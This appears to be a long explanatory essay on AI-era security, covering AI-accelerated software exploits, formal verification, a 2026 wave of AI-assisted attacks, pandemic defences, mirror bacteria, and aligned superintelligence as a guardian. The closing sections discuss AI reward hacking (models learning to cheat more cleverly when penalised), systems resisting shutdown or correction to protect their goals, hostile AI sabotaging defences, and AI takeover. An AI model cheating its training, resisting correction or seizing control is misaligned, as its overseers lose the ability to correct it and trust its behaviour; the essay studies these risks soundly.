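Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Turning a fix into an attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic found that its models could now do much of the work, and in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the updates reached users. According to Verizon, AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. For flaws like these,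 the relevant comparison is therefore no longer between 43 days and several months.

Automatic updates would help, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends them for all devices. Hospitals and factories often can't use them as freely, because an update that breaks a machine may do more immediate harm than the flaw it was meant to fix.

### Why finding almost every flaw may not be enough

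Suppose a program has 100 critical flaws, and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one before an attacker does. If the outcomes are independent, defenders find all 100 first only about 37 per cent of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. The table shows the results for other numbers.

| Number of flaws | Chance of finding each one first | Chance of finding them all first |
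|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.004% |
| 30 | 99% | 74% |

The third row also describes a company whose new code adds 100 flaws a year for ten years. Even defenders who are very good at finding flaws will almost certainly miss some over that time. In the last row, developers have removed a class of flaw that accounted for 70 of the original 100. Defenders are no better than before at finding each remaining flaw, but their chance of finding them all doubles because there are fewer to find.

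Developers can limit the damage from a missed flaw by building a program in separate compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't reach the others. If compartments contained the damage from nine out of ten missed flaws, the chance of avoiding a serious break-in would rise from 37 to 90 per cent, as in the second row. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, recommends this kind of containment because patching alone won't solve the problem.

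Whitehouse also recommends memory safety. In some older programming languages, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers have long exploited such mistakes. Memory-safe languages prevent them automatically, so rewriting a program in one removes that class of flaw from the rewritten code, however good attackers' AI systems become.

Searching for flaws with AI offers no such guarantee, because even when one model finds nothing, the next may find something. Mozilla used an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search Firefox 148, then found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla attributes the improvement partly to better ways of using the models, but whatever the cause, the earlier search had probably missed many flaws.

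### Proving that a program is secure

Formal verification proves that certain flaws don't exist, rather than searching for them. Developers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must never do. A person or an AI system then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a separate program called a proof checker confirms each step.

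Ordinary testing can't achieve this, because a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to try. A proof can cover all of them at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² for every pair of numbers.

Proving that a program is secure used to take experts so long that few projects could do it. Vitalik Buterin argued in September 2026 that AI has changed this. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* quotes his reasoning that if AI can prove theorems as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem and the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, it can also prove that even a very complicated program is secure. He called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring" if people get organised. He also thinks it is no longer enough for developers to verify only the parts of a program they consider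 critical, and that AI makes it possible to verify the whole program.

Buterin was answering Liron Shapira, an investor who had claimed that AI would undermine Bitcoin's security and could halve its price within two years. Buterin keeps almost 90 per cent of his wealth in cryptocurrency, so he has an interest in the answer, but he would also lose heavily if he were wrong.

His argument is convincing as far as writing proofs is concerned. Proofs about software are often long and tedious, which is less of an obstacle for an AI system than for a person. If a program isn't secure, no valid proof of its security exists, but the failed attempt to write one may help developers find the flaw.

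People also don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because the proof checker rejects false steps. This partly answers the worry, raised in the debate over *AI 2027*, that hostile AI systems could deliberately build bad defences. A hostile system would find it hard to get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could still do damage if people also let it write the specification.

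### What a proof leaves out

Mathematicians already understand and accept the statement of a famous theorem before they try to prove it, but "this program is secure" has no such agreed meaning yet. Buterin points out that the claim may cover protection against forged messages, leaked keys, a compromised server and several other dangers, and that a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important.

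Even a simple specification can leave out something important. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The developer also needed to specify that the output contains the same numbers as the input. AI can help people look for such gaps, but nobody can prove that a specification includes everything its users care about.

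A proof also depends on the operating system and hardware the program runs on. A verified banking program isn't safe if the operating system lets an intruder change the program's memory, or if the chip doesn't behave as its designers described. Buterin accepts this and wants open, verifiable designs for operating systems and hardware too, but replacing hardware takes much longer than updating a program.

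Old systems are a bigger obstacle. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, which found that energy companies and other critical industries still use systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet. A better way to write new software doesn't protect these systems, so somebody has to replace or isolate them.

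A proof also doesn't stop people from giving intruders access. In the NCSC's report, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing, in which an attacker tricks somebody into helping, and the misuse of valid accounts. A program can meet its specification and still let in a thief who has an employee's password. AI can help against such attacks without proving anything. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

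### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using programs that direct AI models through the stages of a break-in with little human help. Developers built many of these programs so that organisations could test their own defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers were exploiting basic weaknesses such as default passwords and badly configured systems, rather than newly discovered flaws or even known flaws that organisations had failed to patch. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

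MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports a similar conclusion from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency said on 30 November that the tools hadn't changed attackers' methods or the weaknesses they target, but let them attack more organisations, faster. CISA had responded to numerous incidents but didn't say how many.

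Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission. *Double Trouble*, published by the news site Nippon.com, reports 830 breaches in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. Between April and June there were fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous financial year.

These figures probably exaggerate the rise in separate attacks, because a single attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. The commission's data also don't show how many of the attackers used AI, though many are thought to have done so. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* describes a survey by the MM Research Institute that found a smaller increase. It counted 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September, up 49 per cent on the year before, and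 another 31 in the first 13 days of October. The daily average therefore rose from about 1.7 to about 2.4 in October. Leaks at firms with 300 or fewer employees nearly doubled.

On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to attack critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* linked the warning to a series of break-ins, including one into an FBI database of warrants and background checks. US officials increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China, which rejected the allegation.

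Attackers gained ground in the autumn, but not because they had caught up with the best closed models. According to a November FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, users of one common attack tool mostly chose cheap Chinese models. The lag between open and closed models matters for finding new flaws in well-defended software, but it gives little protection to an organisation with a default password, which a cheap model can exploit. Formal verification wouldn't have stopped many of these attacks either.

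The NCSC's judgement that nearly all the attacks were preventable is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks the agency saw. Current attack tools favour speed over stealth, so investigators are more likely to notice them than to notice a careful intruder exploiting a flaw nobody else knows about. The judgement also shows that effective defences exist, but not that organisations will use them. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that for decades people had "got away with doing tech on the cheap".

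### Why defenders find it harder to use AI

Small or unusual organisations used to have some protection because skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that AI has removed this protection, since attackers can now examine everybody closely. Faster alarms don't fully solve the problem, because even when an alert arrives in seconds, people can still take an hour to decide whether to shut down an important system.

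Organisations could let AI systems make such decisions, but a mistake might stop a factory or a hospital. Attackers don't have to worry about breaking the victim's systems. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, and warns that automated defence may struggle to keep up. He suggests starting with low-risk actions, such as advising a human, and researching how to prove that an automated action is safe.

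Roth proposes that organisations give attackers less to attack by keeping only the features, outside connections and stored passwords they can justify, and by shutting down some services altogether. Like memory safety, this removes opportunities for attack instead of racing to patch them. It doesn't require defenders to have better AI than attackers, but it does mean giving up some convenience.

Open-weight models can help defenders too. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also reports a critic's reply that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

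In October 2025, Whitehouse predicted that AI would eventually leave Britain far more secure, after "quite a painful correction" (The Independent, *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*). He thought that organisations unable to use AI for defence would suffer most. Whether Britain ends up more secure depends on how quickly organisations remove old weaknesses and how many new ones they add. If they replaced a tenth of their remaining insecure systems each year and added no new ones, the number would halve about every six and a half years. If they added insecure systems as fast as they replaced them, the number would never fall and patching would only buy time.

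## Engineered pandemics: what partial protection can achieve

People usually treat biology as the hard case for defence, for two reasons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas stopping a new virus with a vaccine means designing the vaccine, making and delivering billions of doses, and persuading the public to accept them. The virus also spreads by itself in the meantime, so an attacker needs to cause only the first few infections.

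Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and, like Covid, passes between people who feel well. Nobody knows whether such a virus is possible, though viruses with each of these properties exist. He thinks the best reply to this scenario is that people would prevent the attack in other ways, such as screening orders for genetic material, and would have AI to help them. This reply doesn't require any single defence to be perfect, because an epidemic dies out if it spreads too slowly.

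### The threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. If R is 3, one case leads to three more, then nine, then 27. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak ends. Defences can end an outbreak by preventing more than 1 − 1/R of transmission. When R is 3, that threshold is two-thirds, so a 70 per cent cut is enough and brings R down to 0.9. When R is 15, about that of measles, the cut has to exceed 93 per cent.

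The table shows how many people would eventually catch the disease if people mixed at random, nobody was immune at the start, and everyone who recovered stayed immune.

| R without defences | Cut in transmission | R with defences | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 3 | 94% |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.9 | Close to none |
| 15 | 70% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 15 | 94% | 0.9 | Close to none |

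In the third row, three in ten of the contacts that would have spread the disease still spread it, yet almost everyone escapes infection. A defence can therefore fail often for individuals and still protect a population. A single infection isn't a catastrophe if R is below 1, whereas Leong's objection assumes that one failure eventually will be. Such a defence doesn't stop people releasing pathogens, but it can greatly reduce the hazard rate, the yearly chance of catastrophe, by keeping most of the resulting outbreaks small. The fourth row is closer to what Leong describes, because the same 70 per cent cut slows a measles-like disease but hardly changes how many people catch it.

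Several weak defences can combine into a strong one. If three independent measures cut transmission by 40, 30 and 30 per cent, 29 per cent of transmission remains (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7), and an R of 3 falls to 0.88.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen each order against databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer is suspicious. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how American companies and the government developed the practice step by step after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002. This screening was still largely voluntary in the United States this September, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

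A new federal policy on DNA screening covers federally funded science, but Congress would have to extend it to everyone else (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Bills that would require wider screening are before the Senate and the House.

Screening is cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a British estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and notes that free screening software exists. Recognising a dangerous sequence that isn't on any list is harder, and it matters more as AI gets better at designing new ones. Under a US standard due to take effect on 13 October, companies were to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble a known threat. Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has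 No Clear Playbook* (2026) pointed out that eleven days before that date, the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

Screening has no helpful threshold like the one for R. Cleaning the air in 95 per cent of buildings would bring most of the benefit of cleaning it in all of them, but if 95 per cent of DNA suppliers screened their orders, a determined attacker could look for one of the others. China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, so ChinaTalk wants screening on the agenda of US-China talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could also spread screening by requiring it of suppliers that sell to American customers.

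Even universal screening would do nothing about a natural pandemic. It helps against attackers mainly by making attempts rarer, so other defences are needed to deal with the attempts that succeed.

### Noticing an outbreak early

People shed viruses into sewage before they see a doctor, and sometimes without ever feeling ill. The US wastewater surveillance system tests samples from more than 1,300 treatment sites serving 147 million people, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. In Oregon, researchers later tested stored samples and found measles in some collected about ten weeks before the first reported cases of an outbreak.

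The US wastewater surveillance system costs about $125 million a year. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like Covid. For the whole country, that is about $500 billion, or roughly 4,000 times the annual cost.

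Most of these tests detect only the pathogens they were designed for, and they sometimes miss even those. Wastewater tests missed a strain that caused about 5 to 10 per cent of American measles cases in 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses*. Officials later changed the laboratory procedure to detect it better.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so there is no need to choose a target. The largest public set of such data from wastewater comes from the CASPER network. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites that together serve 13 million people, less than a tenth of the number the ordinary tests cover.

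The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the US government to spend up to $100 million a year on a national version. Nasal swabs at 20 airports would account for $44 million of this, and IFP estimates from simulations that they would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015 per cent of air travellers. Testing aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a different set of pathogens before they had infected 0.04 per cent.

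Those are small percentages, but 0.015 per cent of the US population is about 50,000 people. If R is 3 and each round of infections takes five days, 50,000 new cases in one round become about 12 million in the round 25 days later. In a model from *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026), environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, but its advantage shrank when a disease was highly transmissible.

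Somebody also has to interpret the warning and act on it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that it might soon have more suspicious sequences than its human reviewers could handle, so AI models now do the initial review. Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security (2026) sees a gap between detecting a signal and acting on it in every metagenomic system now in use or development.

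### Cleaner air

Filters and ultraviolet light are attractive because they work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. They clearly clean the air, but the trial evidence that they prevent infections is much weaker.

The largest recent trial, reported in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 91 English care homes either to have portable HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, in bedrooms and communal rooms or to carry on as usual. Among 1,158 residents, those with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter and the others averaged 1.04. After adjustment, the rate with filters was 8 per cent lower, but the margin of error ran from 36 per cent lower to 33 per cent higher. A halving of infections is therefore unlikely, but a cut of a quarter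 remains possible.

The filters may have moved too little air. Staff ran the bedroom units on their quietest setting, which cleaned 60 cubic metres of air an hour, or about two air changes an hour in a 30-cubic-metre room. More powerful units would have been noisier and colder, and Hay and colleagues doubt that residents would have accepted them. Residents may also have caught most of their infections through touch or at close range, where a filter across the room does little.

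Evidence from schools is mixed. In *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025) compared working purifiers with identical-looking machines without filters in a trial in 200 American classrooms. They found no significant fall in the chance of high exposure to viruses, though the purified air contained about one fewer kind of virus. The review *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* reports an Italian trial in which purifiers cut absence by 11 per cent.

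Ultraviolet light kills microbes instead of trapping them. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) switched conventional ultraviolet units on and off over two years in the shared areas of four Australian care facilities (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*). Infections were 9 per cent lower with the units on, a difference that could have been due to chance. A further analysis, added because the trial ran longer than planned, found a statistically significant fall of 12 per cent. The units didn't clean the air in residents' own rooms.

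Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that appears safe for skin and eyes within exposure limits, so it can shine directly into an occupied room. Columbia University reports that it reduced infectious airborne virus by 99.8 per cent in one occupied room. In a Danish trial of 12 care facilities, the facility with lamps only in its common rooms had 88 per cent fewer hospital-treated infections than those without lamps. The facility that also had lamps in bedrooms had only 31 per cent fewer, a difference that could have been chance. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) take the weaker result with more lamps as a sign of bias or chance. They didn't assign the facilities at random, and the paper lists the lamp manufacturer among its affiliations. Larger randomised trials would show whether the laboratory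 results hold in real buildings.

Buterin's estimate that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold looks optimistic in light of these trials. If filters cut transmission by only 36 per cent, the best result compatible with the English trial, his combined reduction would shrink from 18-fold to about sevenfold, and the R of measles would still be about 2. The comparison is rough, because residents could still catch infections that staff and visitors had picked up elsewhere, whereas Buterin assumed clean air almost everywhere. He might also reply that future systems will be far better than a quiet portable filter.

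Few places have even the portable filters. Only five of the 91 English care homes were already using one. Fifteen filters per home would cost about £10,000 over five years, including electricity and replacement parts, or £154 million in total for all care homes in England.

### Respirators and vaccines

A well-fitting respirator also works against unidentified airborne pathogens, and it doesn't require a new building. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles, though leaks around the edges reduce the protection in practice. It reduces both the amount of virus an infected wearer releases and the amount a healthy wearer breathes in.

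Suppose a respirator cuts both the amount of pathogen its wearer breathes out and the amount they breathe in by 70 per cent. If everyone wore one, only 9 per cent of transmission would remain (0.3 × 0.3), and an R of 3 would fall to 0.27. If only half of people wore one, 42 per cent would remain and R would be about 1.3, so the outbreak would continue. Hospitals use respirators routinely, but most people don't keep one at home. At an assumed $30 for a reusable model, equipping every American would cost about $10 billion. Respirators would do little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects, and people take them off to eat and sleep, often next to their families.

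Vaccines can protect people all day, but they have to match the pathogen. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. The international vaccine coalition CEPI has since adopted a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days, though delivering it would take longer. Protection also depends on how many people accept the vaccine. One that prevents 80 per cent of transmission would bring an R of 3 down to 0.84 if 90 per cent of people took it, but only to 1.3 if 70 per cent did. The first American order for Pfizer's Covid vaccine cost about $20 a dose, which is cheap compared with a pandemic.

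One hundred days is too long to wait for a vaccine if nothing else slows the disease. In the example above, with 50,000 new cases and an R of 3, most of the country would catch the virus within about two months. If respirators and cleaner air cut R to 1.2, the outbreak would still grow, but after 100 days only about 11 million people, or 3 per cent of Americans, would have caught it. A defence that only buys time would then prevent most of the infections, because a vaccine that can end the outbreak would arrive while nearly everyone is still uninfected.

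### Repeated attacks and slow construction

Even with R below 1, an attacker can cause many infections by starting many outbreaks. If an attack infects n people directly, the average total number of cases is n/(1 − R). An attack on 1,000 people would lead to 10,000 cases at an R of 0.9 and 2,000 at an R of 0.5. Ten such attacks a year could kill a great many people without ending civilisation. They would also strain a defence that people must prepare for each attack, such as a vaccine, much more than one that runs all the time, such as air cleaning.

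Attackers might also have a more contagious pathogen. Permanent defences that cut transmission by 80 per cent would stop the spread of any pathogen that would otherwise have an R below 5, but not one as contagious as measles. If AI makes such pathogens easier to design, R will stay below 1 only while the defences improve fast enough to keep up.

Building permanent defences is slow, and most of the benefit comes near the end. Suppose all transmission happens indoors, a country upgrades 5 per cent of its buildings each year, and each upgrade prevents 80 per cent of transmission in that building. For a disease with an R of 3, R would still be 2.4 after five years and wouldn't fall below 1 until the 17th year. If superintelligence arrives within five years, as some forecasters expect, at most a quarter of the buildings would have been upgraded by then.

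A government might also tire of funding these defences. The Independent reported that the Trump administration had proposed cutting the budget for wastewater testing from about $125 million a year to about $25 million, although most state programmes depend entirely on federal money. Colorado had funding until 2029, but some other states needed the federal money to get through the next year.

### Silent infections and mirror bacteria

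A slow infection without early symptoms could reach much of the population before anyone thought to respond. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Testing wastewater and nasal swabs may miss some of these pathogens, and SecureBio thinks a comprehensive system will probably have to test other samples too, with blood among the top priorities.

Mirror bacteria would be worse, because reducing R might not stop them. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same handedness for its proteins and its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to mirror bacteria. Common Dreams quotes 38 scientists who warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in a substantial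 fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. NTI adds that the bacteria might also resist antibiotics and escape existing detection tools.

If such bacteria lived in soil and water, people could catch them without meeting an infected person. Were the environment to infect 1 per cent of people each year, about 40 per cent would have been infected after 50 years, even if nobody passed the infection on. Filters could protect people indoors, but not crops or forests. Mirror bacteria are therefore a serious candidate for a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easily made technology able to end humanity, though at present they are neither cheap nor easy to make. Researchers estimate that creating them would take ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

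The main defence against mirror life so far is a decision not to create it. On 12 December 2024, researchers published a 299-page report on the risks and called on scientists to pause the work and on funders not to pay for it (American Association of Immunologists, 2025). Many of the scientists involved had been working towards parts of mirror life, and Nielsen notes that they publicly gave this up. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

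This is the most direct form of differential technology development, and conditions were unusually good because the technology is years away, few groups could pursue it, and NTI sees no clear scientific or medical reason to try. That may change if AI makes the work cheaper and easier. Some of the signatories, writing in Think Global Health, say they know of no scientist who still has mirror life as a long-term goal, but argue that self-restraint isn't enough. They want governments to turn the scientists' concerns into lasting policy, because if mirror bacteria become feasible, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from making them.

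## Aligned superintelligence as the permanent solution

The scientists who gave up work on mirror life can't stop scientists in 2060 from resuming it. Officials retire, governments fall and treaties lapse, and each generation has to be persuaded again to pay for defences against disasters it has never seen. If some technologies stay dangerous for as long as anybody can build them, defences against them have to last just as long. The strongest version of Leong's claim is that only an agent more capable and more reliable than human institutions could keep the yearly risk near zero permanently, and that an aligned superintelligence is the only candidate. It wouldn't age, and it could watch every laboratory and data centre at once and respond within seconds.

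Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that such permanence is technically possible. Advanced AI would let people store a detailed description of almost any set of values without loss, and build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years or more. Storage is the easy part, since computers already keep several copies of a file and use the good ones to repair damaged ones.

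A superintelligence could have several copies of itself check each important decision. If each check misses a fatal mistake one time in 100, and the checks are independent, all five checks would miss it only one time in ten billion. But copies of one AI system share its blind spots, so five checks may be little better than one at catching mistakes caused by a flaw in the original design.

To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years at a constant level of risk, the guardian would need a chance of fatal failure of about one in 100 million a year. No human institution comes close to that, which is why Leong looks beyond them.

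### What the guardian would need

A superintelligence would need the right goals. Its owner may not be trustworthy, and if obedience is therefore not enough, someone has to decide what the system should count as good. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the system itself work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agreed, though nobody knows how much they would agree.

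Teaching a machine what people value looks easier than it did in 2019, when leading researchers were still debating whether it was possible. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains. But a system with that knowledge can still pursue other goals.

The goals would also have to stay the same while almost everything else about the system changed. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that most agents have a reason to protect their goals, because a future self with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones. That helps if the goals are right, but it may not be enough, because a system that designs its own successor has to solve the alignment problem again for something more capable than itself.

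The guardian would then have to detect and stop every dangerous rival, which would make it what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines this as a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A singleton can be good or bad, and could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system.

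A singleton could leave nearly everything to existing governments and step in only to prevent catastrophes. Even this limited role would eventually require it to know what people were doing on their laptops, if laptops catch up with supercomputers as quickly as Buterin expects.

Finally, existing states would have to accept the guardian or be unable to stop it. A country with nuclear weapons might decide to attack while it still could if it saw someone building a system able to overrule it.

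The plan fails if any of these four conditions is not met. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all four is 41 per cent.

### A single act in place of a permanent guard

Yudkowsky has suggested giving an AI system a more limited task. He calls it a "pivotal act", meaning one that improves humanity's prospects so much that it still makes a large difference a billion years later. In practice he means an act that stops anyone else from building an AI system that would kill everybody. His usual example, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is using an AI system to build microscopic machines that melt every graphics processor, the type of chip companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the system would have to be.

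The developers would only have to align such a system well enough for one limited task, and could then switch it off. They wouldn't have to decide what is good for humanity. But melting the world's chips is an imperfect defence, because factories could make more. It would solve the problem permanently only if it left behind a lasting means of prevention, or if people used the delay to find one. In the second case, the pivotal act buys time, like the measures Leong criticised.

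The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. If a laboratory intends to shut down all its rivals by force, both the rivals and governments have reason to fear it and race against it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, doubts that a single pivotal act is necessary. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and use up the opportunities that a misaligned system would need to grow quickly. If he is right, aligned AI systems could help a great deal by strengthening many imperfect defences at once, without becoming a singleton.

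### The hazard test applied to the guardian

Like any other imperfect defence, a superintelligence that can fail would eventually do so if its yearly risk of failure stayed constant. But it would have a good chance of never failing if that risk kept falling fast enough. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every ten years, for example, that chance would be about 98.6 per cent. A system able to study its own mistakes and rebuild itself might manage this, but human defences could also improve in this way. Leong's contrast between imperfect institutions and a near-perfect machine is therefore better understood as a forecast that the machine is more likely to keep improving.

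Relying on one guardian also creates a single point of failure. Suppose ten regions look after themselves, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a given century. The chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion. If a single world system has a 1 per cent chance of collapse, each region is ten times safer, but all ten are far more likely to collapse together. The comparison favours separate regions only for disasters that stay within a region's borders. An engineered pandemic would spread across them, and supporters of a singleton are concerned with disasters of that kind.

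Nielsen applies a similar test to political systems. He thinks a political order is bad if it has to be implemented perfectly to avoid terrible results, however attractive the perfect version may be.

### Whether near enough is good enough

People could live with a guardian whose goals were slightly wrong if it let them correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, for example by shutting it down or changing its goals, even though most systems would have an incentive to resist.

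In "Corrigibility" (2017), Christiano argued that corrigibility creates a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes, meaning that an AI system that starts out close enough to them would move closer. Suppose a system has only a rough idea of what its overseers want, but understands that they want to know what it is doing and to be able to fix its mistakes. It would help them find its faults and make its successors easy to correct, because the overseers want both, and small errors would therefore shrink over time.

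A simple model shows what this requires. Let e be the size of the error in one generation of AI systems. Suppose the next generation inherits a share a of that error and adds a new error b:

next error = a × e + b

If correction removes half the inherited error each time (a = 0.5) and each generation adds one unit of new error (b = 1), the total settles at b/(1 − a), or two units, whatever the initial error. If a is 1.1, inherited error grows by a tenth with each generation, so an initial error of one unit reaches 6.7 units after 20 generations, even if nobody makes another mistake. The basin argument amounts to the claim that a is below 1. Even then, some error remains unless new mistakes also become smaller.

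Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects errors to grow when companies use AI systems to do alignment research for the next generation of systems. "Mistakes get amplified up the chain", Mowshowitz (2026) wrote, and he thinks this could happen even if the system doing the research means well. He considers alignment one of the hardest subjects for an AI system to get right, because it is connected to so much else.

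An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog offers a practical version of the hopeful view. It proposes that developers assume an early, broadly human-level system might be misaligned, and build many largely independent ways to detect and correct this. The essay compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. They would include audits of the system's internal workings, tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release.

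Adrià Garriga-Alonso was confident enough in such methods to leave a job in AI safety, and told Transformer there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been smooth and no new model will be so far ahead that it can take over. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve.

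This optimism is hard to reconcile with a singleton. Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on no AI system getting far enough ahead to overpower the rest, while a guardian has to be that far ahead to stop its rivals. Developers could learn from failures up to that point, but they would have had no way to test the last step beforehand.

Yudkowsky doubts that people can count on corrigibility at all, since a system that plans ahead to achieve a goal will predict that being switched off would prevent it from doing so. Some recent evidence also suggests that correction can backfire. In lectures introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argued that current training produces models that aim for high scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Overseers could then believe that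 e was shrinking while it was growing.

Christiano said that nobody could yet count on any of the proposed fixes. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This doesn't refute the basin argument, which is about systems that already want to be corrected, but it does suggest that developers may not know how to build one. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, according to Singh (2026) in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*

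### When a mistake becomes permanent

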